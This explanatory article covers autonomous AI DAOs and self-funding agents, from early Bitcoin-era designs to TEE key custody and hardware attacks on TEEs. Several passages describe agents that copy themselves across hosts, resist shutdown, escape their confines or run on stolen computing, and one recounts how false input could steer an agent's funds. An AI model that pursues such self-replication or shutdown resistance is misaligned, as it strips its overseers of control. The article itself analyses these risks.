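# Autonomous AI DAOs: software agents that earn, pay their own running costs and reinvest without human control

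## What is an autonomous AI DAO?

An autonomous AI DAO is an AI-run entity that controls its own funds on a blockchain, pays its running costs from them, and reinvests what is left without human approval. DAO stands for decentralized autonomous organization, a term that now usually means a pool of money that people govern together through rules in code. Many autonomous AI DAOs, however, have no members or votes and consist of one or a few programs with access to a wallet.

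The word "autonomous" can mean that a program pays its bills without a person approving each payment, that it earns enough to cover those bills, or that nobody can stop it. A program can have any one of these properties without the other two, but people often take evidence of one as evidence of another.

### The building blocks

A blockchain is a record of accounts and transactions that many independent computers keep in agreement, so that no single operator can quietly rewrite it. Every account has an address, a public string of characters to which anyone can send money. A private key, a long secret number, authorises payments out of the account, and a wallet is the software or device that stores the key and signs with it. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, a single private key controls the basic type of account, and the key's holder must sign every transaction from it (Xia, Li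 and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Web 4.0*). The network checks only that the signature is valid, not who or what produced it, so a program with access to the key can spend the money as a person could.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold funds and runs when a transaction calls it. Its author cannot recall it after publishing it unless the code includes a way to pause or replace it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) cites the standard example, an investment fund named The DAO. Halting its contract in 2016 required a contested change to the rules of the entire Ethereum network.

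Every transaction costs gas, a fee that the blockchain charges based on how much computation the transaction requires. Xia and colleagues put a plain transfer at 21,000 units of gas and the creation of a simple smart-contract account at 381,489, about 18 times as much.

A token is a unit that a smart contract keeps count of, and it can stand for money, a vote, a share or nothing in particular. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer aims to keep it at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. It suits an agent with bills to pay because its value is steadier than that of other cryptocurrencies. However, Circle and Tether, the companies behind the two best-known dollar stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3, a research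 group that spans several universities). An agent that keeps its savings in those coins can therefore lose the use of them even if its private key stays secret.

An agent, in the older sense, is any software that carries out tasks towards a goal set by a human. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) traces this sense back some decades. Newer agents take instructions in ordinary language and use a large language model, an AI system trained on text, to interpret them. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a description of the current situation. The model produces an action, such as a web search, a piece of code or a payment, and the software carries it out and feeds the result back for the next round. Engineers call this tool calling, which *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) defines as the use of structured calls to outside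 services in place of free text.

Most leading language models run on their developers' servers, and the developer can refuse a customer. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on a suitable machine without the developer's consent. The developer therefore can't cut off an agent that uses such a model, but whoever provides the machine still can.

### Earn, hold, pay, reinvest

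An autonomous AI DAO is an entity that repeatedly earns money, pays its own running costs and decides how to use what is left, with no person approving the steps. In a hypothetical example, a program sells short market reports for a dollar each. Customers pay in stablecoin to an address whose private key the program holds. From that balance, the program pays for the model calls that write the next report, the server it runs on, and blockchain transaction fees (gas). If it sells forty reports a day and its daily costs are thirty dollars, it has ten dollars left. It can save that money for a bad week, pay for a better model, advertise, or rent a second server and start a copy of itself there.

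*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a speculative work on agents that keep running after their owners die, calls the loop a "digital metabolism" and lists a wider range of income sources: trading, selling analysis or model output, and launching tokens. It also claims that such an agent can go bankrupt but never die, because anyone can top up its wallet. However, topping up the wallet revives the agent only if its code, memory and access to its key still exist somewhere, because a cloud company will delete a server whose bill goes unpaid.

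The AI can have more or less say in how a DAO reinvests its money. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes blockchain infrastructure that agents could use, in which smart contracts allocate a fixed percentage to each type of cost, keep a minimum reserve and automatically reinvest any surplus. Nobody approves the spending, but whoever set the percentages, rather than the model, has decided most of it.

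A looser, widely used definition covers far more systems. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy and sell, defines an autonomous financial agent as language-model software that holds financial assets or payment credentials over time, plans and makes transactions itself without human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges. This excludes assistants that ask for confirmation before they trade, trading bots that follow fixed rules, and chatbots that give financial advice but cannot act on it. It includes a shopping assistant that uses its owner's card without asking for approval, even though the owner pays all the assistant's costs and can quickly cancel the card.

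### Software at the centre, people at the edges

In May 2014, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin tried to clarify this vocabulary in a guide on the Ethereum blog. *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (Buterin, 2014) sorts entities by whether people or software make the decisions at the centre, and whether people or machines do the work at the edges.

| | People at the edges | Machines at the edges |
|---|---|---|
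| People at the centre | Organisations, including decentralised ones | Robots |
| Software at the centre | DAOs | AIs and other autonomous agents |

Another distinguishing feature is internal capital, which is property that the entity itself holds and can use to reward people for doing things. Buterin classed BitTorrent, the file-sharing network, as a decentralised application and gave it as an example of software without internal capital. Any entity that earns and spends its own money necessarily has internal capital.

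His autonomous agent needs no particular human, and nobody even has to know it exists. Computer viruses already met that description in 2014. His benign example, which is very close to an autonomous AI DAO, is a cloud-computing business that starts on one rented server, rents more as its profits grow, and installs its own software on them. The simplest version he imagined can rent only from a fixed list of companies. A more versatile one can work out how to rent from any provider given a link to its website, and later ones can rewrite their own software or enter new industries. He thought such agents were among the hardest things to build because they operate in a hostile environment, where a dishonest hosting company could, for example, find every copy of the service and replace it with one that cheats.

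An AI-run entity belongs in the bottom row of the table, and its column depends on what it buys. The report seller pays only for computing, so it counts as an AI. Buterin described a DAO as an entity that lives on the internet by itself but relies heavily on hiring people for tasks it cannot do, so the report seller would become a DAO in his sense if it hired freelancers to interview traders. If its developer reviewed each week's spending plan, it would move to the top row, regardless of what its website claimed.

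Buterin acknowledged that the line between the rows is less firm than the table suggests, because people who control all the information that reaches a decision-maker control the decision. He imagined the suppliers of data to an automated company colluding to make it send all its money to a certain address, by falsely reporting that this would buy ten years of computing. The worry applies with some force to language-model agents, which act on text that strangers can write. Buterin proposed classifying an organisation by how its participants regard such collusion. They treat it as a defect in a DAO and as the normal way of deciding in an organisation run by people. By that test, on his reading, people ran even Bitcoin for a few hours in 2013, after an accident split its blockchain in two. The operators of the large mining pools agreed in a chat room which branch to abandon, and users accepted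 the result.

### How an ordinary DAO differs

Most of today's DAOs belong in the top row. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (Hassan and De Filippi, 2021) defines a DAO as a blockchain-based system that enables people to coordinate and govern themselves through self-executing rules, with no central party controlling the governance. It also quotes the Ethereum white paper, in which Buterin gave members or shareholders the right to spend the entity's funds and modify its code. In practice, a member proposes a payment and holders of the DAO's token vote on it, usually with one vote per token. If the proposal passes, a smart contract carries out their decision by releasing the money.

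Token voting has worked less well than its designers hoped. Anyone with tokens can vote, but a few very large holders often settle the result, according to Fortune (2026), which cites reporting by the Wall Street Journal. In 2022 one person gathered enough tokens of Build Finance DAO to control its votes and then drained its treasury. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports that Buterin now considers token voting inefficient and open to capture, and that he suggested AI as one remedy for the fatigue of voters who face too many decisions. In that proposal AI would help the members, whereas an autonomous AI DAO has no members. It has no vote for a large holder to capture, but someone who obtains its private key or takes over its server can capture it more completely than any voter could.

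Hassan and De Filippi describe a disagreement that explains why the same name is used for both. Some people take "autonomous" to mean that a DAO runs without human intervention, while others require only that it not depend on the whims of a small group. Autonomous AI DAOs are autonomous in the first sense. They fit the word "organization" less well, since most people take it to mean several people with a common goal, and a single program with a wallet has at most one participant.

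### Self-sovereign agents

A newer term, "self-sovereign agent", drops the word DAO. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, defines it as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without continuing human participation. Under this definition, the agent must have four properties. Operational independence means it performs its tasks without real-time oversight. Resource autonomy means it obtains and spends enough money, computing credit or services to keep going without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move or copy itself between machines, so that no single actor can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it changes its strategies and tools as conditions change.

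An agent can be self-sovereign in this sense without choosing its own goals. Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that pursue a goal their developer gave them, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and do not change it.

They arrange the properties in four levels, which are most useful for showing the different ways agents can stop running. A Level 1 agent can use tools and work through long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment. The sponsor can end it by stopping the process or revoking a password.

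A Level 2 agent holds and spends its own money and meets the break-even condition, meaning its expected revenue at least equals its full running costs. It can therefore keep running without a sponsor. But it still runs on a particular host, or through an account that required someone's identity, and the host can switch it off however much money it has.

Level 3 agents copy themselves by renting new machines and transferring their keys, instructions and memory to them. To stop them, opponents have to shut down copies faster than new ones start. The agents' methods stay the same, so they remain vulnerable to changes in their market or in the rules of the platforms they use. A Level 4 agent can revise its methods and code, test the revisions, and put them into use. Qu and colleagues name no single action that would end such an agent, and they describe its developer as having launched it and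 given up control.

By their account, nobody has built a Level 4 agent. They cite partial examples such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. They note that most of these projects are fragile because they have only one source of income, usually from issuing a joke token.

The earn-and-reinvest loop corresponds to Level 2, so an entity can meet the full definition of an autonomous AI DAO even if a hosting company can still shut it down with one command. Agents also need not reach the levels in order. A wealthy enthusiast could pay to run hundreds of copies of an agent on hosts around the world before any of them had earned money. The copies would be hard to remove but far from self-supporting.

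### Why a wallet does not make an agent independent

In the August 2026 revision of their survey, Allen and colleagues describe as an industry misconception the belief that giving an AI agent a cryptocurrency wallet makes it autonomous. They trace the mistake to AI researchers and blockchain developers using "autonomous" to mean different things. AI researchers call a system autonomous when it acts on its own perception and learning rather than only following pre-programmed rules, which the survey calls intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers call a smart contract autonomous because outsiders cannot tamper with it, censor it or shut it down. The survey calls this execution autonomy.

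A smart contract that swaps one token for another by a fixed formula has a great deal of execution autonomy but no intelligence. Today's language-model agents are intelligent enough to choose their own steps, but they have little execution autonomy because an administrator can turn off the server they run on. Giving an agent a wallet doesn't make its model more capable or prevent the administrator from turning off the server.

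Allen and colleagues argue that the agent does gain automation, the ability to trade and pay by program without a person's approval. Ordinary finance can provide that too. They concede one better argument for blockchains, which is that the payment network processes an agent's transactions like anyone else's and makes them hard to block. This protects the payments but not the machine that requests them.

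Combining the two kinds of autonomy is an engineering problem because a large language model is far too big to run inside an ordinary smart contract. The part of the agent that makes decisions has to run on physical machines that somebody owns. Developers try to limit the owner's control with trusted execution environments (TEEs), parts of a processor that isolate a program and its secrets from the machine's owner, but the owner can still shut the machine down.

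The survey calls the extreme case an unstoppable autonomous agent, meaning one that cannot be shut down. Someone might release one on purpose, or an agent built to provide a service might escape its confines and copy itself elsewhere. A wallet is optional in this definition, so an unstoppable agent might have no money of its own and run on stolen computing power. "Cannot be shut down" here means that no one party can stop the agent alone. Allen and colleagues pose as an open research problem how anyone could detect and shut down such agents on infrastructure where no single party has the authority to intervene. That problem would make no sense if stopping them were impossible by definition.

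### Four questions to ask of any project

People usually control an agent in several separate ways, and a developer can give these up one at a time. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which presents a prototype agent on a public blockchain, describes how this could happen. If the agent earns and spends its own income, its funder can no longer stop it by cutting off money. Storing its key in secure hardware or splitting it among several parties also takes away some of the operator's control. If a committee takes over a decision that depended on a single key, the holder of that key can no longer make it alone. If the agent can derive new keys for offspring, it can reproduce. Each change looks modest alone, but together they produce a self-funding, self-replicating agent that no single operator can halt, although it still depends on the underlying blockchain. The paper therefore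 treats a way to pause the agent by vote as a precondition for adding income and replication.

Four questions bring out which holds remain in a given project.

1. Who holds the keys? A developer who kept a copy of the private key can empty the wallet at any time. Qu and colleagues describe a variant in which all copies of an agent share one wallet with their developer, who can then hinder them by withdrawing the funds. If the money is in stablecoins, the issuer belongs in the answer too.

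2. Who pays? Income from customers differs from a founder's gift, a grant, or the proceeds of selling a token to speculators. The costs have to be complete as well. A project whose developer quietly pays for the server has not covered its costs, however healthy its wallet looks.

3. Who can change the code? This includes the agent's written instructions and the model behind it, as well as any smart contract with an upgrade function. A company that supplies the model over the internet can replace it with another version.

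4. Who can switch off the machine? The candidates are the hosting company, whoever holds the account with that company, and the model's supplier if the agent does not run an open-weight model for itself.

Suppose the report seller described earlier runs in its developer's cloud account, with its private key stored in a file there. It pays all its bills from its own earnings and operates without anyone's approval, but the developer can still read the key, rewrite the instructions, or delete the server at any time.

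## Where did the idea of software that owns itself come from?

The idea dates from 2011, when a user named julz wrote on a Bitcoin forum that a program with its own bitcoin wallet could buy the hosting it needed and sell services to people or other programs. *terra0* (Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire, 2016) quotes the post, in which julz guessed that even a fairly dumb agent might survive for a while and that any profit would most obviously go to its programmer. Later proposals mostly left the profit with the program instead.

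### A file host that rents its own servers

Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, answered julz with a worked example. *StorJ* (Maxwell, 2011) describes a file-hosting program whose customers pay in bitcoin before they upload. The minimum payment covers 24 hours of storage and one download. Every further day and every byte transferred reduces the balance. Downloads stop when the balance falls below zero, and StorJ eventually deletes the file if nobody tops up the balance.

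The revenue pays for the server, and any surplus can buy advertising, graphic design, or a second server for a copy of the program. StorJ has no way to judge whether a design looks good, so it can show two versions to different customers and keep the one that works better.

Maxwell saw that the program would get stuck when it needed a hosting company it had no instructions for, because no AI at the time could work out how to set itself up there. His solution was to buy the knowledge from people, in a deal that makes cheating unprofitable:

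1. StorJ invites offers for a script that installs it on a new host.
2. The winning bidder supplies the script and puts up more than the full cost of starting the copy.
3. The parent program starts the copy, tests it and sends it customers. At first it relays their traffic so that it can check the service.
4. The copy pays the parent a share of its profits. If it stops paying, or customers complain, the parent shuts it down and keeps the money.
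5. Once the copy has proved itself, the parent repays the bidder with interest and gives the copy control of itself.

A bidder with a bad script therefore loses the deposit, and an honest one earns a return. The deal gives less protection against the hosting company, which could steal the wallet from its own machine. Maxwell proposed copying the wallet only to hosts where earlier copies had survived for a long time. Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent*, an early guide to the idea, points out that a simple program, unlike a person, can't warn others or go to court when it is cheated.

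A storage company, Storj, later borrowed the name for a different design, according to Hypepotamus' *Startup Storj Rethinks Object Storage with Their Open Source Network*. Its published protocol automates the trade in storage by letting computers on a network negotiate contracts and pay one another, but the business itself has human founders.

### The self-owning taxi

Mike Hearn, a former Google engineer who also worked on Bitcoin, applied the idea to machines that people can sit in. He spoke about machines as economic agents at a festival in Edinburgh in August 2013, as Duivestein (2014), in *The Future of Money*, reports, and he later explained his self-owning taxi in the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*

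Passengers would post their trips on an electronic marketplace, and driverless cars would bid for them. Fares would pay for fuel, insurance, maintenance and programmers to improve the car's software. The car would test new software on half of its pick-ups and compare the results before adopting it. Profitable cars could pool their surplus to order another car from a factory. The new car would give them part of its profits until it had paid off this "birth loan", and would then belong to itself. A car that could not cover its costs might try another city or switch itself off until demand recovered. If it ran out of money for fuel, it would end up as salvage.

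Hearn wanted the cars to keep only a small reserve, which would make rides cheaper than those of a company with shareholders. David Bailey, a car-industry specialist at Aston Business School, replied that big fleets would still outcompete them because they buy and build more cheaply. His objection applies to any self-funding agent that competes with companies. The agent has no owner to pay profits to, but it buys in small quantities and may pay more for everything else.

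Hearn called the taxi a thought experiment, and nobody was building it. He expected firms such as Google and Uber to dominate the roads instead.

### A sculpture and a forest

Artists got further than the programmers, partly because an artwork can attract money without competing on price. Primavera De Filippi, an artist and legal scholar, began the Plantoid series with collaborators in 2015. A Plantoid is a welded metal plant with a bitcoin wallet. Passers-by tip it, and the money is meant to pay for the next Plantoid.

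CoinDesk (2015) describes a plant whose leaves unfurl as its balance grows and which displays colour and light once the balance reaches a threshold. The project's website put that threshold at perhaps $1,000 for the first plant. A smart contract on Ethereum would then commission designers and artists the makers had found to build the next one. *Android blockchain plants and the artists of the next renaissance* describes a contest in which artists propose designs and donors vote on them, with royalties for the artist who built the parent plant.

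So people choose what the money buys. People or software outside the contract must also handle the tips, because an Ethereum contract cannot spend bitcoin. The series had reached number 16 by 2023 with Gazelli Art House's *Plantoid16*, a sculpture that generates animated poetry when someone sends it cryptocurrency. The numbering is not proof that each sculpture's tips paid for the next.

The terra0 project, which began at the Berlin University of the Arts, proposed a forest that buys itself. Seidler and his co-authors planned for the founders to buy land and sign it over to a smart contract in exchange for tokens representing a debt. The contract would sell licences to fell trees and use the income to buy the tokens back. Once the contract held all the tokens, the forest would owe nothing and could start buying more land.

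In the white paper's simplified calculation, a hectare of middle-aged spruce costs about €10,000 and produces up to 10 cubic metres of wood a year. At €30 per cubic metre, it earns €300 a year, so the forest pays off its price in about 33 years. The paper notes that this leaves out the rising value of the trees as they age. The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the system, which turned out to matter more.

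The group tested the idea on a tenth of a hectare east of Berlin, which had about 100 conifers and was lent to it for free. By the white paper's figures, a plot that size would earn about €30 a year. Weird Economies' *the development of terra0* recounts that satellite pictures for counting the trees cost more than the wood could bring in, and that the group could not find buyers for such small amounts. The forest therefore failed the break-even condition described above. The contract also did not own the land, and its legal status was unclear.

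In 2018 terra0 turned to smaller experiments. One of them, Premna Daemon, was a bonsai tree with sensors, cameras and a contract on the main Ethereum network. Its funds came from donations rather than earnings. Visitors to a website gave ether, Ethereum's own currency, and the software paid a little of it to the gallery hosting the tree whenever the tree needed water, light or trimming.

The group has since changed direction. *The New Autonomous Forest Experiment on Ethereum* (Peaster, 2025) describes the group's Autonomous Forest, which belongs to a German non-profit association. Token holders vote on what happens to the land, and the association must carry out any decision that is lawful and fits the project's mission. Despite its name, the project is close to an ordinary DAO in which people make the decisions.

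### McConaghy's AI DAOs

Trent McConaghy, the founder of the blockchain project Ocean Protocol, combined the ideas of AI and DAOs in a series of essays in 2016, including "AI DAOs, and Three Paths to Get There". He argued that a DAO could provide the money an AI lacked, and the AI could make the decisions a DAO could not make by itself.

*The Future of DAOs is Powered by AI*, an article from the DAO software maker Aragon, draws on the essays and describes three positions that AI could take in a DAO. At the edges, token holders let bots vote for them, and the bots never miss a vote. At the centre, an AI trades the treasury's funds directly. In a swarm, many simple programs each do one job, such as checking prices or exchanging tokens, and together run a whole service.

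Unlike Maxwell and Hearn, McConaghy could start with money that people had already pooled, in his example the roughly $150 million held by the investment fund The DAO. If all its token holders gave their votes to bots, he wrote, AI would manage that money and nobody could turn it off. But people would lose control only if the token holders could not take their votes back. In Aragon's design for AI at the centre, the program can make trades up to a set value, larger trades go to a vote, and members can withdraw the program's permission altogether. The DAO was short-lived, as Hassan and De Filippi note, and McConaghy's version of it was never built.

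### Why a contract needs someone to call it

The projects that used Ethereum were limited because a smart contract cannot start itself, however intelligent the software is. It runs only when a transaction calls it, and every transaction has to begin with an account that has a private key and can pay the gas. A contract has an address and a balance but no private key. One contract can call another, but something outside the blockchain has to make the first call.

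A contract with a million dollars and an instruction to buy land on 1 January will therefore do nothing that day unless someone sends it a transaction. The design in the terra0 white paper relied on three components that a person could switch off: a service called the Ethereum clock to wake the contract periodically, a program on a server to analyse the satellite pictures, and an oracle (a service that copies outside data onto the blockchain) to deliver the results.

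The usual solution is to pay strangers. The author gives the contract a function that anyone may call, and the function checks whether some condition holds, for example that the contract has saved enough to reproduce. If so, the contract carries out the action and sends the caller a reward larger than the gas the caller paid. The caller's profit is

reward − (gas used × price per unit of gas),

and people will watch for the chance to call as long as this is comfortably above zero.

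Suppose an action uses 400,000 units of gas and the reward is 0.01 ether. At a gas price of 20 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether), the call costs 0.008 ether and the caller keeps 0.002. If the price rises to 30 gwei, the call costs 0.012 ether and nobody has a reason to make it, so the contract sits idle until gas becomes cheaper. A developer could avoid this by having the contract refund the actual cost plus a margin, but its balance would then fall faster when the network is busy. Once the contract can no longer afford the reward, it stops until someone sends it money or calls it at a loss.

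This arrangement gives outsiders little power over the contract. A caller chooses when to trigger it, but the code determines what happens next. If one caller loses interest, any other can step in.

### The self-employed contract

Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami built a complete example of a contract that earns money, pays its callers and copies itself, which they describe in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024). They wrote the paper in 2022 at Alternative Machine, a company that works on artificial life.

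Each agent is a contract with a "genome", a set of stored values from which the code draws a branching, coloured figure. The drawing method adapts Biomorph, a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that grows tree-like shapes from a few simple rules. The agent sells its pictures as non-fungible tokens (NFTs), unique tokens that each represent one item. Marketplaces such as OpenSea did not let contracts list their own goods automatically, so a buyer sends ether directly to the agent and must offer more than its set price. The code computes the pictures on the blockchain, so the agent does not need a web server to store them.

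When an agent has saved enough ether, anyone can call its reproduction function and collect a reward. Putting a full copy of a program on Ethereum is expensive, so the agent creates a very small contract that holds a new genome and runs code from a shared contract. Mutations in the new genome change the offspring's appearance and behaviour. Agents whose pictures sell for high prices can afford more offspring, so the taste of human buyers drives the evolution. Sharing code saves gas, but one serious bug could affect every agent at once.

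Masumori and colleagues ran the system in 2022 on Rinkeby, an Ethereum test network, and concluded that it worked well. It had grown to 225 agents when they wrote the paper. The run is good evidence that a contract can sell, save and reproduce through outside calls. It does not show that a contract can earn enough to cover its costs, because buyers paid for the pictures and callers were rewarded in test-network ether, which has no market value.

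The paper, written for a 2022 conference, announces a launch on the main network before the conference. The version released in 2024 still describes the launch as a plan and reports no sales for real money.

They also wrote that they would not control the agents after launch. They would run a sales website and call the contracts for rewards, as any third party could. If the shared code has no upgrade function, the agents are strongly independent, because there is no private key for the maker to copy and no rented server for a hosting company to switch off. However, each agent can sell only one kind of picture and cannot develop another product if people tire of it.

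### What language models added

The early designs fixed in advance what the program would sell, and they handled anything that needed judgement by running simple tests or hiring people. Maxwell's StorJ, for example, had to auction the job of writing an installation script. Large language models removed much of this rigidity. A current model can read a hosting company's documentation and write the script itself. It can also do many kinds of work people already pay for, such as programming, research and writing, so an agent is no longer tied to one product.

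Unlike Masumori's agents, language models do not fit inside a smart contract, so an agent that relies on a language model still needs a host machine. As with StorJ, the host could delete the agent or take its wallet.

Even a much smaller AI can have the same problem. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* places Masumori's contract in the same line of work as Spore.fun, a later experiment with agents in secure hardware. The paper adds its own agent, a tiny neural network, and a public blockchain verifies every step the agent takes. The agent ran on a test network for 2.36 days, and its host had to resume it twice in that time. The blockchain could reject a false step, but the operator could still halt or seize the agent.

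## How can software hold money that its maker cannot take back?

Anyone who can read a running program's memory can copy the private key in it, and the copy works as well as the original. The developer of the report seller could promise never to touch its earnings, but customers could not check the promise. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, which describes an attempt to give an AI sole control of its accounts, points out that people cannot choose to forget a secret they have seen. Deleting the developer's copy of the key proves little, since there may be another copy. The key to a basic Ethereum account also never changes, so an agent whose key has leaked can only try to move its money to a new address before a thief takes it.

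The maker can permanently give up control of an agent's money only if the key is generated where the maker cannot see it. Most ways of holding the money do not meet this condition.

### From a file on a server to a shared key

The simplest arrangement is to keep the key in a file on the developer's server, where the developer, the hosting company and any intruder can copy it.

With a custodial wallet, a company keeps the key and the agent sends it payment requests. The company can check each request against limits before signing, for example $50 a day and only to listed suppliers, which limits how much a hijacked agent can lose. But the company can also refuse to sign, and a developer who opened the account can normally change the limits or close it.

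Several parties can also share control. A multisig wallet is a smart contract that pays out once enough separate keys have signed. Threshold signing splits a single key into shares, and the holders compute a signature together without reassembling the key. If any *t* of *n* shares are enough to sign, *t* holders acting together can take the money, and nobody can spend it once more than *n* − *t* shares are lost.

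Suppose an agent, its developer and a trustee hold one share each, and any two shares are enough to spend the money. The developer cannot take the money alone, but the agent cannot spend it alone either. Giving the agent two shares would let it spend alone, but anyone who can read its memory could then spend everything. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, note that shared custody lets people collectively override an agent, which many developers would count as an advantage.

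A smart-contract treasury has no private key to steal, and its code can cap payments or restrict them to certain recipients. However, the contract must check that instructions come from the agent, usually by verifying a signature, so the agent still needs a private key. A thief who copies that key can spend whatever the contract lets the agent spend. Storing the key in the contract would expose it to every computer on a public blockchain because, as Allen and colleagues put it, blockchains do not natively enforce confidentiality.

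### Creating the key inside a TEE

A trusted execution environment addresses the original problem by closing the memory to the developer and the host. In Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two current designs for servers, the protected area holds a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that the processor stops all outside software from reading this area, including the cloud provider's operating system, and in many designs encrypts it too. An agent can then create a wallet in four steps:

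1. The processor loads the agent's virtual machine and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The agent generates a private key from random numbers, works out the matching address, and publishes only the address.
3. The agent asks for a signed report that contains both the address and the fingerprint. This is remote attestation. The signing key comes from a secret in the processor, and the manufacturer issues certificates that vouch for it.
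4. An outsider checks the signature against those certificates, then compares the fingerprint with one computed from the published source code.

The outsider now knows which program created the address, but someone still has to read the program to check that it keeps the key secret, because a TEE will also run code that emails the key to the developer. *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* therefore tells sceptics to audit the source code as well as the attestation.

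*Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes the result as keys that nobody can extract, not even the person who deployed the agent. An experiment in 2024 briefly came close to this.

### The tee_hee_he experiment

Nous Research, an AI company, built the experiment with Teleport, a project of the blockchain research organisation Flashbots. Their code repository, *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, dates from 29 October 2024. The agent, tee_hee_he, had an Ethereum address and an account on X (formerly Twitter), and ran in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX.

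The wallet was the easy part, since the agent generated the key inside the TEE and its code never sent the key anywhere else. The X account was harder, because people had created it and X offers several ways back into an account to someone who no longer knows the password. The team closed them one at a time:

1. The agent opened a web browser inside the TEE and asked the developers for the password to an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options and set a new password. The developers had chosen an email provider that could not restore access to anyone who lost the password.
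2. It logged into X, set a new password there too, and linked the account to that email address. It then removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended every open session.
3. It immediately produced an attestation containing the account's username. The published code could reach this point only after changing the passwords, so the attestation was evidence that the agent alone now had them.
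4. It obtained a token, a credential that lets software use an account without the password, and posted a message every 30 minutes.

The agent had nothing to sell, so the experiment tested custody, not whether an agent could support itself. It is still a useful demonstration of custody, because other people could check the main claim instead of relying on the developers' word.

The developers kept some control, despite the word "free" in their title. Seven days after launch, the program printed the account credentials in a log so that a person could recover the account or pass it to another AI. The developers could also end the experiment at any time by unplugging the one machine that ran it.

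The setup also could not guarantee that the language model was making the agent's decisions, because the model ran outside the TEE. The agent reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and Nous Research acknowledges that the team trusted OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. A dishonest intermediary could have replaced the model's replies with its own and so written the agent's posts without seeing a password. The same attack would work on an agent that asks an outside model what to buy. An agent can prevent this by running an open-weight model inside a TEE, but this requires much more powerful protected hardware.

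### Who can approve the next version?

tee_hee_he ran on one machine for a short period. A business has to survive broken servers, and a key that exists only in one protected machine disappears with it. Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* comes from the company whose software, dstack, ran tee_hee_he. It recommends keys of this kind for development, testing and single machines. For anything larger, dstack uses a key-management service, a separate system that stores or recreates keys and delivers them to approved programs.

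*Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, a draft design by Zhou and Yin, assumes that attackers can break a TEE. It therefore replaces unrecoverable keys in hardware with a key management service that smart contracts govern. The service holds one root key and computes each application's key from the root key and details that identify the application. Phala's *Key Management Protocol* adds that the root key could itself be a threshold key, so an intruder would have to break into several machines to get it.

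When a replacement machine starts, the service checks its attestation and looks up the approved code fingerprints in a smart contract. Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* explains that the service releases the key only to approved versions. The contract also lists approved machines. If the hosting system moves an agent to a new server, Phala requires the contract's owner to approve that server before the agent can recover its key.

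According to Phala, that owner is by default the account of the developer who created the application. This causes the upgrade-key problem. The developer cannot read the private key from the running version, but can write a new version that prints the key, approve that version's fingerprint, start it, and take the money. All the agent's attestations up to then would have been true. Customers therefore need to check who can approve the next version as well as what the current one does.

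Developers can reduce this power by transferring ownership to a multisig wallet and adding a timelock, a compulsory delay between announcing a change and making it. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends the combination for the key service because it prevents secret changes. Customers are warned of a change but cannot veto it. An agent watching the contract could in principle use the delay to move its money to an address whose key the new version would not receive.

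A developer could also give up ownership. That would prevent theft through an upgrade, but it would also prevent anyone from fixing a bug or approving a new machine when the old one failed. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, warn that sealing a language-model agent against tampering can amplify the harm if its decisions are flawed or someone has hacked it, especially if it has no off switch. A developer may have good reasons to keep the power to upgrade, but customers cannot easily distinguish them from an intention to steal.

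Even when the developer is locked out, users must still trust the people who run the key service. Phala operates the contract that governs its service, and an application's owner has no control over it. *On-Chain KMS*, by Phala customer Lit Protocol, explains that without such a contract, the TEE provider's own server would decide which machines receive keys. With the contract, a multisig group must agree to any change. This is safer than trusting one company's server, but enough members could together still approve a dishonest program. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to checking dstack applications, treats developers and administrators as possible attackers but assumes that the key service and its contracts work correctly.

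### A secret key on a machine that someone can switch off

Allen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of protection that a trusted computer can offer. Confidentiality keeps data secret, integrity prevents tampering, and availability keeps the system running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides the first two. Blockchains are strong on availability. Bitcoin, according to the survey, has had no major outage for well over a decade.

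An agent's money stays on the blockchain even if the TEE running the agent stops. If the machine stops for good and the only copy of the private key is lost with it, anyone can still see the money, but nobody can spend it, including the developer. Backing up the key prevents that loss but creates a second place from which someone could steal it.

### Breaking the seal

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the TEEs in current use. A team at KU Leuven in Belgium reported extracting sensitive data from protected servers with a home-made device costing less than €50. Their attack, Battering RAM, and a similar one named WireTap worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. In October, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extended the approach to the newer DDR5 with an attack called TEE.fail.

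All three rely on a device that sits between the processor and its memory. Sakurai traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to a weakness in the encryption that an observer can exploit, which is that the same data at the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted text. According to press coverage quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a TEE.fail attack takes three minutes. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, which a host who owns the server already does.

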